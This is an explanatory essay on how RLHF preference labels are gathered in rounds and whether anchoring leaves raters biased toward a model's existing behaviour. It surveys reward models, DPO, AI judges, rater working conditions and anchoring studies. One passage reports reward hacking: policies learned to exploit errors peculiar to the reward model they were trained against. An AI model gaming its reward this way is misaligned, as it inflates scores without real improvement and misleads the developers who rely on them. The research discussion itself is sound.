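# Anchoring and loss aversion in raters who see a model's earlier outputs

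## How preference data is collected in rounds and used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices. A person, called a *rater*, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a *preference label*. Training on many thousands of these labels steers the model toward the kind of response raters choose. Developers use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is helpful.

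Developers usually collect labels in rounds. They sample responses from the model, have raters label them, retrain the model, and repeat the process with the retrained model. A rater who stays for some weeks therefore reads responses from several versions of the same model. Psychologists have found that what people see first can shift their later judgments toward it (anchoring) and that people often weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain (loss aversion). Either tendency could bias a rater toward what the model already does. How much that would matter depends on how training uses the labels.

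### One prompt through one round

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, written for a ten-year-old. The model being trained, called the *policy*, assigns a probability to every possible response and generates one by sampling from that distribution. The rater sees two sampled responses and picks A, which is built around a comparison with waves in a pond, over B, which restates a physics textbook paragraph in slightly shorter words.

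*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually detailed account of this step at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers hired online chatted with the model and chose between two candidate responses at each of its turns. The conversation continued from the chosen response and typically produced about four comparisons. Raters could also mark how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as wins and losses, ignoring the strength of the preference.

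Such choices are noisy. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so it would make little sense to read each label as a fact about which response is better. The usual approach is to treat a label as the outcome of a biased coin toss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each response has a score r, and the chance that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

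$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A scores one point higher than B, the chance that A is preferred is σ(1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%.

Nobody observes the scores, so the developer trains a second network, the *reward model*, to estimate them. It is typically a copy of the language model with a last layer that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard training loss for one label as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the reward model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choice rates over the whole dataset fit the observed ones as closely as the network allows. Adding the same constant to the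 score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

The formula has no term for what the rater read beforehand. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists some of the influences combined in the single number, including the rater's psychology, the interface, and the framing of the comparison. If an earlier output made A look better, the reward model cannot separate that effect from A being better.

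In the last step the developer trains the policy to produce responses with high scores, while charging it for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt and y a response. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The KL divergence takes the responses that the new policy generates and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each has become compared with the reference policy; β sets the price per unit. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The problem has an exact solution:

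$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

So the new policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its score. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the reference policy produces A 20% of the time, and A scores one point higher. With β = 0.5, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and A's share goes from 20% to 65%. Real training only approximates this, since the exact solution requires a sum over every response the model could write. The new policy then supplies the pairs for the next round, so most of the answers raters see will include ponds.

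Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the solution to express a response's score as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The developer can then put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the labels. This removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning but keeps the same assumption about how raters choose.

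### Why developers collect fresh labels

Preference data is collected in rounds because a reward model fitted to a single initial batch learns only from the first policy's outputs, and training then moves the policy toward responses that score higher than nearly anything in that batch. Bai and colleagues tested how reliable reward models are on such responses by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the reward model used for training giving the higher scores, because the policy had learned to exploit errors specific to that model.

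Their remedy, iterated online RLHF, was to have crowdworkers compare outputs from the best current policy, add the new comparisons to the old ones, fit new reward models, train new policies and repeat. They did this roughly weekly for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons, on top of 96,000 helpfulness comparisons from earlier models. Because they trained a new policy each time instead of continuing with the last one, almost nothing carried over between rounds except data. Any bias that raters had picked up from earlier outputs would therefore have had to reach later policies through the labels.

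In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and another on an equally large set split evenly among the initial model, a best-of-several sampling stage, and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy. The design doesn't separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of the sampling stage, and crowdworkers both labeled the training data and judged the policies, so any taste they shared would have counted as improvement. Still, the test is decent evidence that comparisons from better models are more useful for training than the same number from the initial model. They are also harder to predict, as the final reward model correctly predicted 74% of held-out choices on the initial model's pairs and 67% on the weekly ones.

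*Llama 2*, Meta's 2023 model, went through a similar weekly cycle, and Meta kept 1.5 million older open-source comparisons in the training data throughout, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the procedure as slow and expensive. Contracts for labels follow a similar schedule. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical smaller contract, which costs about $500,000 and delivers a batch of labels every week for six weeks. The hope is that the data will visibly improve the model by week four or five. Developers want the pairs to be "on-policy", which here loosely means that they come from the current family of models. Lambert adds that the need for such data "is not well documented", and the public case for it relies heavily on the fact that successful projects used it.

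### Who does the labelling in 2025 and 2026

*AI judges*, models that do a rater's job, have since taken over much of the comparing. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs one to ten dollars or more and an AI label less than a cent, and says that AI feedback eventually became the default. The research he cites supports having people label the hard pairs and AI judges label most of the rest.

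In many published recipes, developers now use human labels to train a judge, then use the judge to train the policy. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from the chip maker Nvidia, describes this method. Nvidia trained a large language model to compare responses, using two collections of human preferences and some synthetic safety data. During policy training, this judge compared 16 new responses to each of 128 prompts at every step. Nvidia arranged each prompt's responses in a ring and compared each response with the next, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair. Each response appeared once in first position and once in second. This came to 2,048 comparisons per training step, which would have cost about $2,000 with human raters at Lambert's lowest price.

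The recipes differ a good deal in how much of the older loop they keep. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), also from Nvidia, still fits a reward model to 82,000 preference pairs. Around 50,000 come from two public datasets of human preferences, and the developers constructed others by having a stronger model write bad answers and a weaker one write good ones. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses an AI judge to compare every pair of responses. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes a judge trained on 262,834 examples, then a further round whose objective contains neither a reward model nor a frozen reference policy, so the KL-penalised formula above does not cover it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's latest series, departs furthest from the older loop. DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, and on tasks that are hard to verify,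 the model under training judges its own outputs, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

It is harder to tell how the leading closed models use preference data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning". Lambert thinks that nobody outside the labs knows the balance between human and AI labels in the newest models, and that the labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

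So we should expect human exposure effects in fewer settings. The human labels behind Nemotron 3 Nano's judge came from general collections, not from weekly comparisons of successive versions of that model, so its raters had little chance to get used to it. The concern applies most directly to developers who buy labels batch by batch on their own model. It also applies to chat products that sometimes ask a user to choose between two responses, since that user may have been reading the same model's answers every day for months (though some companies use those choices only for evaluation). AI judges can also have earlier outputs in their context, but they raise separate problems.

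### What counts as drift toward existing behaviour

*Drift toward existing behaviour* means that raters' labels favour responses like the current model's more than they would if the same raters had labelled the same pairs without seeing the model's earlier outputs.

Drift can be measured on a set of response pairs by marking the response in each pair that is more typical of the current model, for instance the one to which the policy gives the higher probability per word. Drift is a positive p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the share of choices that go to the typical response when raters have seen earlier outputs, and p₀ is the share when they have not. If the shares were 63% and 60% (invented figures), the drift would be three percentage points. The 60% alone would not be evidence of drift, because after several rounds of training a model's typical answers should be good, and raters should like them.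 The difference could also be negative if raters had grown tired of the model's style. Because raters can't forget earlier outputs on request, an experimenter would have to assign them to the two conditions at random to estimate the shares.

Ordinary project data can't replace such an experiment. For example, Bai and colleagues noticed that quality differences between certain models looked smaller than in an earlier study. They had mainly changed how they sampled responses, but they also suspected that the crowdworkers' expectations had shifted, because most had by then been talking to better models, or that the crowdworkers were different people. All of these changed together, so the data could not confirm a shift in expectations, which is the kind of exposure effect at issue here.

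Holding the pairs fixed matters because the current model generates them. If it almost never uses ponds to explain the sky, raters will rarely have the chance to choose an answer that does, and few labels will favour ponds whatever the raters think of them. The model's existing behaviour can therefore persist even when raters are unbiased.

A model may also change slowly for reasons unrelated to raters. If β is 5 instead of 0.5 in the two-response example, A's share rises only from 20% to about 23%, even with the same labels and the same one-point preference for A, because the stronger penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. Developers use very different coefficients. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

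A model's outputs can lose variety even as its behaviour moves far from the old model's. With β at 0.1, A's share jumps to 99.98%, so the model gives practically one answer, which the old model gave only a fifth of the time. Bai and colleagues expected RLHF to reduce variety and put several versions of the model in front of raters at once, partly to offset it. A model trained on tilted labels can still change, which makes the tilt hard to detect from outside. If exposure cut the measured preference for A from one point to half a point, then at β = 0.5 A's share would still double, from 20% to 40%, and only the missing comparison group would show that it should have reached 65%.

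## Which earlier outputs raters see

Raters see a model's earlier outputs in five main ways. They may read the earlier turns of a conversation before judging the next reply, compare a new version of the model with an old one, edit a draft that the model wrote, rate the same family of models for months, or use a product every day and occasionally vote on its replies. An earlier output may still be visible when the rater chooses, or the rater may remember it. After enough reading, raters may also come to expect certain habits, such as opening every explanation with a one-sentence summary, even if they don't remember any particular answer.

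An earlier output's effect on the rater's choice also depends on whether it resembles one response in the pair more than the other, since raising both scores equally leaves the choice unchanged. For example, a rater who has just read three explanations built around ponds can show a preference for or against ponds only if one of the new responses includes a pond and the other does not.

### Earlier turns of the same conversation

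In Anthropic's 2022 project, each chat continued from the reply the rater had picked, so by the third turn a rater was reading two earlier replies they had preferred. Bai and colleagues note that this tended to improve helpfulness conversations. In their red-teaming task, where raters tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, conversations got worse.

Sometimes both candidate replies came from the same model, so the earlier turns would resemble both about equally. To compare two models, the researchers had raters chat with both at once, with each model supplying one reply per turn. If a rater chose model X's reply on the first turn, both models continued from that reply on the second. The earlier output would then resemble X's new reply more than its rival's, though perhaps not by much, because language models tend to pick up the style of the text they continue.

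The conversation so far is part of the prompt, so the reward model gets it as input too. This makes it harder to call a preference for replies that resemble the earlier ones a mistake. Someone who has had two replies in short paragraphs may reasonably want the third in short paragraphs, and a reward model that learns this has learned something true about conversations.

In the open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the earlier turns that raters read did not depend on their past choices. The dataset used a pool of 17 models to generate new assistant turns for multi-turn chats. Three to five annotators then judged only the last turn, comparing responses from two different models. If the models were drawn evenly and independently, which they may not have been, the model that wrote any given earlier turn would have written neither final response in about 88% of pairs.

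### A new version beside an old one

In OpenAI's early project on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*) put summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and various baselines in the same batches, along with summaries that the posters had written. Few comparisons were between a policy and the model it was trained from. The label counts include 416 comparisons between a supervised model and the policy trained from it by reinforcement learning, and 395 for a later pair of the same kind. Another 11,346 comparisons were between two samples from a single supervised model.

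Labelers first read the summaries without the original post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. Labelers therefore got their first idea of the post from the summaries, many of which a model had written.

Other projects also showed the same person outputs from several models. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers gave each output a score from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the outputs for that prompt. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds and took the two responses to each prompt from different models, which could differ in training data and alignment recipe.

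When a pair includes an old version's output, raters see it as one of the two responses. But if the screen labels the responses only A and B, the old version can serve as a baseline only for a rater who recognises its style from earlier work.

In a Google study, *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025), about 100 paid raters described an image in at most 12 words and then spent five turns refining it. On each turn the rater saw 16 images in four columns and picked a column, and the system used these choices to propose the next set. Afterwards the raters went back over the turns and judged whether each set was better than the previous one, so the baseline was explicit. The study produced more than 7,000 sequences.

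The prompts changed between turns but the model did not, so raters were comparing earlier and later outputs of the same system. To build a simulated user from the data, Nabati and colleagues assumed that people choose according to their inherent preferences, though they conceded that previous interactions might bias them. This assumption suited their goal of training a better image assistant, but it means the study does not estimate the bias.

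### A draft the rater edits

Llama 3's annotators could also improve the response they had chosen, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and having it revise the response. Meta then ranked the edited response above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one.

In the sky prompt example, a rater rejects the pond answer because it contains an error, picks the textbook paragraph and shortens two of its sentences. The edited version is ranked first, but it is still a textbook paragraph. The rater sees the draft while working, and the text they endorse is an edit of that draft. The label "edited over chosen" pushes the policy away from the draft, but only as far as the edit went. If the model makes the revision, the result may stay even closer to the model's usual style.

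A rater who wrote an answer from scratch might have produced something quite different, or something worse. Editing takes less effort than writing and fixes faults that choosing between two responses can't, so there are good reasons to collect edits even if they stay close to the model's wording.

### Months with the same family of models

Meta collected over a million preference comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators became more familiar with the task and worked more efficiently, and that the share of pairs they called nearly equal rose sharply. Meta attributes the rise to better models, which more often produced two equally good responses. That probably explains most of it, but raters who had grown used to the models' style might also have stopped noticing some of the differences within it. The batch totals can't separate the two explanations.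 Meta also added new annotators and collected more multi-turn samples over the same period.

In Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers accounted for roughly 80% of the data when the researchers checked, and the researchers kept working with a selected list of workers throughout. If the same share held for the 86,000 comparisons collected from the initial model alone, each of the 20 judged about 3,400 pairs from that model on average. Nobody remembers that many pairs, so whatever carried over must have been mostly habit. Bai and colleagues suspected that veterans may also have had more esoteric conversations because the project discouraged repetition, so experience could change the prompts raters wrote as well as the choices they made.

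Stiennon and colleagues, unusually, checked whether their labelers changed over the course of the summarisation project. They kept good labelers for the life of the project and worried about "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the criteria that labelers apply, so most batches included comparisons between their supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. The rate at which labelers preferred the model's summaries stayed roughly constant, within noise.

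This evidence comes from real preference raters and counts against a large effect. If long exposure had made labelers like the model family's style more in general, they should have rated the supervised model's summaries higher relative to the human ones over time. However, the researchers had trained that model to imitate such human summaries, so the two may have been too alike for a change in taste to show. The check also left out the newer policies, so it would have missed a growing preference for them.

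Workers' accounts give some idea of the training raters get and how long they stay. A contributor to The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, had seven or eight hours of onboarding, with long guides on rating accuracy, instruction following, style and safety. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a rater recounts grading an assistant's replies from 1 to 5 and having to justify each score, preferably in wording copied from the scoring guide. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a trainer who spent six months at xAI improving its chatbot Grok.

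Raters may work for months without rating the same model throughout. A freelancer interviewed by Nieman Lab worked on the platform Outlier in 30-minute blocks and rated responses in real chat histories from products such as Meta AI or ChatGPT. Raters for Google may have more continuous exposure. A Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes contracted raters rechecking the company's responses for each new version.

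### The people who rate ChatGPT

The most detailed account of current practice is *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a September report by the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents. According to the report, OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and rate possible replies. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the prompt, which can include a whole conversation. A "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt, with an overview of what that person has used ChatGPT for before. The contractor then summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies.

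OpenAI's labelers in 2020 read the summaries before the post, whereas these contractors have to form a view of the request before they judge any candidate reply. That order might reduce the influence of whichever reply they read first. It doesn't reduce the influence of earlier ChatGPT turns in the conversation, which the contractor reads along with the request. Those turns may resemble all the candidates about equally if the same version of ChatGPT wrote everything, but may resemble one candidate more than the others if the versions differ.

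Under one instruction guide, replies should reflect the user's intent, help accurately, and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to the documents, contractors should also mark down sycophancy and replies in which ChatGPT anthropomorphises itself, both of which the model already does. These instructions work against drift toward existing behaviour, but only for habits that the developer has noticed.

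OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Some contractors review the work of others, partly to catch raters who use AI to do their rating. These reviewers are not allowed to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools, or to reveal what made them suspicious.

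### Users who vote on what they already use

The French government runs compar:IA, a public website where anyone can rate models (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then vote on the whole of it or react to single messages. The site reveals which models they were only after that. By February 2026 it offered 104 models and had received more than 300,000 unique visitors and 250,000 votes. The average was therefore probably below one vote per visitor, and few people can have learned a model's habits from the site itself.

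Visitors to compar:IA who recognize a model's style probably learned it elsewhere. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and a regular user may find one of two anonymous answers familiar. Hiding the models' names reduces the influence of a brand's reputation, but it doesn't hide their style. Researchers can't tell from the site how often this happens. Visitors need no account, and compar:IA keeps only short-term session identifiers, so researchers can't follow one person's votes over time or tell which assistant that person normally uses. The votes can still be used in training. Of 25 people who had requested the data and answered a survey, 32% used it to train models.

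When a chat product asks its own customers to choose between two replies, their exposure is more direct because they already use the model they are judging. They may remember yesterday's answer to a similar question, but mostly they are used to how the model usually replies. The more familiar reply is the current version's if the company is testing a new version against it, or the more typical of the two if both come from the current version.

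### What developers do not disclose

Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where the company tells users that people may read their chats, and that it pointed to a help page only after the story appeared. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review for users who opt in, and Google tells Gemini users in a notice that people review some saved chats.

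These disclosures concern privacy. To estimate exposure, an outsider would need to know how many of a model's outputs each rater has read, over what period, from which versions, and whether the version that wrote the earlier turns also wrote the candidates. Developers do not generally publish any of this for their current models. Even the more open papers of 2020 to 2024 mostly give totals for batches and models, which are not enough to work out what a rater had read before making a given choice.

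| Kind of exposure | Documented case | How the earlier output is present | Does it resemble one response more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns of the same conversation | Bai and colleagues; *HelpSteer3-Preference*; Project Lily, reported by Cox | Visible | Yes, if the model that wrote the earlier turns wrote only one of the responses; otherwise little difference |
| New version against old | Stiennon and colleagues; for successive outputs of one system, Nabati and colleagues | Visible, as one of the items compared | Yes, it is one of them |
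| Draft the rater edits | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Visible during editing | Yes, the edited response grows out of it |
| Months with one model family | *Llama 2*; Bai and colleagues | Partly remembered, mostly absorbed as habit | Yes, if one response is more typical of the family |
| Users rating a familiar product | Termignon and colleagues, for users who know a model from elsewhere | Mostly absorbed as habit, sometimes remembered | Yes, if one response comes from the familiar model or is more typical of it |

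## How an earlier output anchors a later judgment

Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has just considered. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

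When raters choose between two explanations of why the sky is blue, neither their choice nor the explanation they read five minutes earlier is a number. Whether anchoring extends to their choice depends partly on what causes anchoring. Psychologists have proposed three main causes: people adjust too little from the anchor, they selectively recall evidence that fits it, or the anchor distorts the scale on which they answer.

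### What each explanation predicts for a pair of texts

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor, adjust toward a better answer and stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed version by Epley and Gilovich. A person asked for the freezing point of vodka may start at 0°C because water freezes there. They check whether 0°C is plausible, and if it isn't, they go a few degrees lower and check again until they reach a value that seems plausible. If they would believe anything between −15°C and −40°C, they stop near −15°C, the end of the range closest to 0°C.

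A rater might treat an earlier output in the same way, as a first idea of what a good answer looks like. Suppose the rater has just read an explanation that uses ripples in a pond, and the new pair contains another pond answer and a textbook paragraph. The rater starts with the pond answer, decides it is good enough, and picks it without fully considering the textbook paragraph. On this account, the rater favors the response that resembles the earlier output. This bias should be largest where many answers would be acceptable, and it should mostly disappear when the familiar-looking response contains an obvious error.

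Mussweiler and Strack's selective-recall explanation starts with the comparison question. To decide whether Chicago has more or fewer than five million people, someone considers whether the figure could be five million, which brings to mind the skyscrapers and the busy airport. Those facts are still in mind when the person then estimates the population. A rater who has just judged a pond explanation has likewise thought of reasons why it might suit a ten-year-old, for instance that children have seen ripples. Those reasons also support the new pond answer, so the rater should again favor the similar response. However, this effect should depend on the rater having evaluated the earlier output and not just scrolled past it. A rater who had found the pond confusing would presumably remember that too, and favor the other response.

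Frederick and Mochon (2012) proposed that an anchor distorts the response scale. As *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) summarises their theory, considering a small number makes large numbers feel larger. After thinking about a city of 200,000, a person estimating Chicago's population may find that "three million" sounds enormous and write down one million, even though their impression of Chicago hasn't changed. By analogy, a rater who has read a superb earlier answer might reserve a 7 out of 7 for answers like it and give lower scores overall. But a choice between A and B uses no scale, and a change in the meaning of "7" affects both responses alike, so the theory predicts that earlier outputs will shift ratings but not choices.

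None of the three explanations has fully held up in testing. If people adjust step by step from an anchor, a time limit should leave their answers closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, people's estimates of river lengths were about 1,570 km longer with high anchors than with low ones, and a two-minute limit on the whole task did not reliably change that gap. Time made no difference in the other three studies either. They recommend discarding the current version of the adjustment model, although they still think that some adjustment model has the best prospects. They consider selective recall already falsified by other researchers' experiments.

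*Anchoring without scale distortion* reports an experiment that scale distortion does not easily explain. Participants considered an anchor for an object, answered twelve questions involving other values on the same scale, and then estimated the object's size, weight or other attribute. The twelve later values should have overwritten any distortion from the anchor. Yet the anchor still influenced the estimate, while the last number considered before estimating had little effect.

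*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* is the largest recent comparison of the theories, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants that varied many features of the task at once. Its results fit adjustment and accounts based on noise in people's estimates better than selective recall. Adjustment in some form therefore looks like the strongest candidate, and it predicts a bias in choices. That prediction deserves only modest weight because psychologists built and tested the theory almost entirely on numerical estimates.

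### How large the effect is and when it weakens

Numerical anchoring is among the most dependable effects in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, better known as Many Labs, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 published findings in 36 samples with 6,344 participants, using four questions to test anchoring. People who first read that the distance from San Francisco to New York was more than 1,500 miles guessed 2,850 miles on average, and people who read that it was less than 6,000 miles guessed 3,990.

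Psychologists express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. For the distance question, *d* was 1.17, which would put the average person in the high-anchor group above about 88% of the low-anchor group if answers followed a bell curve. The effect was larger for the other three questions, at 1.79 for the population of Chicago, 2.23 for the height of Everest and 2.42 for the number of babies born in the US each day. All four effects were statistically significant in each of the 36 samples.

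But these anchors were also true. Someone who doesn't know how far New York is from San Francisco learns something from "less than 6,000 miles" and can reasonably use it. Part of the effect may therefore come from people using the anchor as a hint, as raters do when they learn from earlier outputs what a good answer can look like.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average effect at 0.825 on nearly the same scale, and it stays large after corrections for extensive publication bias. Almost 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance in who took part. The average therefore gives little guidance about a new setting such as preference rating, so the conditions that weaken anchoring are more useful here.

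Anchoring weakens or disappears when the anchor is random, when it belongs to a different dimension from the estimate (a height before a price, for example), or when people see it without comparing it with anything. Researchers call the last case incidental anchoring, and it has replicated poorly. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) rejects it and notes that Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from a meta-analysis and new experiments. An output that a rater has read and judged isn't incidental. But it may well belong to a different dimension from a later output, as with an answer about the colour of the sky followed by one about tax returns.

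People who know more about a subject are also less subject to anchoring, according to *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same meta-analysis. A rater who knows why the sky is blue should be harder to sway about whether an explanation of it is correct. It is less clear what knowledge would protect a judgment about which tone is more pleasant.

The evidence on other conditions conflicts. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports stronger anchoring when participants had to keep something else in mind, which would be a concern for developers who pay raters to work quickly through long responses. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, found no such difference in three replications with 657 participants, and warning people about anchoring did not reduce it. The older studies in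 the meta-analysis suggested that payment for accuracy reduced anchoring, but the metastudy, which assigned incentives at random, found little or no effect. Using data from more than 50,000 anchored estimates, Röseler, Weber and colleagues showed in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* that existing tests don't reliably measure how susceptible a person is, so developers can't rely on them to hire resistant raters.

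Preference labels record what people like, and anchoring affects those judgments less strongly and less consistently than it affects answers to factual questions. Economists have tested it mostly by showing people a number before asking how much they would pay for something. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to explain why such studies get conflicting results when the classic factual tasks replicate well. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell, and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. Even in these studies, participants gave a number, which is a different task from choosing between two texts.

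Only one of the time-pressure studies by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues used a forced choice between two answers, which is the format of a preference label. The researchers knew of no earlier test of anchoring in this format. Participants saw a grid of letters for two seconds, then chose between two answers for the number of *b*s, the true count and a wrong number. On some trials they also got a hint that was closer to the wrong number than to the true count. Anchoring should have led participants to pick the wrong number more often after a hint, but they did not.

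In another study from the same series, anchoring reversed. Participants estimated the distance between two European cities by clicking on a line that already showed the anchor as a mark. On average, their estimates went past the true distance, away from the mark, and raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the estimates by about 56 km. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues aren't sure why this happened. They mention other work in which judgments moved away from a nearby value and toward a distant one.

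Counting letters is very different from comparing explanations because it has a right answer and takes seconds. The study's target was also only 100 participants. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that the huge effects from Many Labs apply to preference labels. In Many Labs, people typed their estimates into an empty box, and the anchor influenced the numbers they produced. A rater doesn't have to produce an answer, because both candidates are already on the screen.

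### A standard reply worth 100 points

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) describes the experiment whose material is closest to what a preference rater sees. In it, 77 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each evaluated 50 sets of chatbot replies. The replies came from three small models that the researchers had trained on Reddit conversations. Workers rated them for readability and coherence (whether the reply fitted the conversation) and could use any number they liked.

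Santhanam and colleagues randomly assigned workers to four conditions, which varied whether workers saw an anchor and whether they rated readability and coherence on the same screen or on separate screens. The anchor was a "standard response", the reply that a person had written in the original conversation, shown with a value of 100 for each quality. Workers in the conditions without an anchor saw neither the reply nor the values.

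Workers who saw the standard gave higher ratings. With both questions on one screen, the average was 72.94 with the standard and 58.92 without it. With separate screens, the averages were 69.02 and 61.25, so the gap was about half as large. In the one-screen condition, readability rose more (from 64.97 to 83.13) than coherence (from 52.89 to 62.74). Santhanam and colleagues had expected this difference, and they describe the study as exploratory.

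As they acknowledge, the design cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of the number. The number seems more likely to be the cause, because a small model's output should, if anything, look worse next to a fluent human reply, yet the ratings went up. Telling workers that a human reply scores 100 also gave them a shared scale. Without it, each worker had to invent their own, on which 60 might mean "quite good" or "barely readable". Some of the increase may come from workers using the shared scale as intended.

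The standard also mostly made workers agree more with one another. On one screen, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters match perfectly, rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence. With separate screens, it rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for coherence but fell slightly for readability. A developer who judges label quality by agreement would have preferred the ratings from workers who saw the standard, even if anchoring produced part of that agreement.

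It is unclear how much of this applies to preference labels. Workers rated each reply in absolute terms, and the standard came from a person rather than the models under test. Santhanam and colleagues also averaged all of a worker's ratings, so their results show that ratings rose overall but not whether the standard changed which of the three replies came out ahead, which is all a preference label would record. The closest equivalent in a preference project is a scored example in the rating guide. If the developer took that example from the current model and gave it top marks, raters could learn to use that model's style as their standard. Raters who simply happen to have read earlier outputs see no scores attached to those outputs.

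### Suggested answers on the screen

Much stronger evidence that model output can change people's labels comes from research on *label suggestions*, in which a model proposes a label and a person accepts or changes it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccination and the pandemic. Five workers labelled each excerpt, marking which of 20 themes it touched on, such as "Getting back to normal" or "Mistrust or Skepticism".

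One group worked without help. The other groups saw themes that GPT-4 had picked for the same excerpt, either listed below it as "Suggested tags" or "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted in the form. Schroeder and colleagues then calculated how many of GPT-4's suggested themes the workers had also applied, requiring progressively more of the five workers to agree.

| Workers who had to agree | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
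|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

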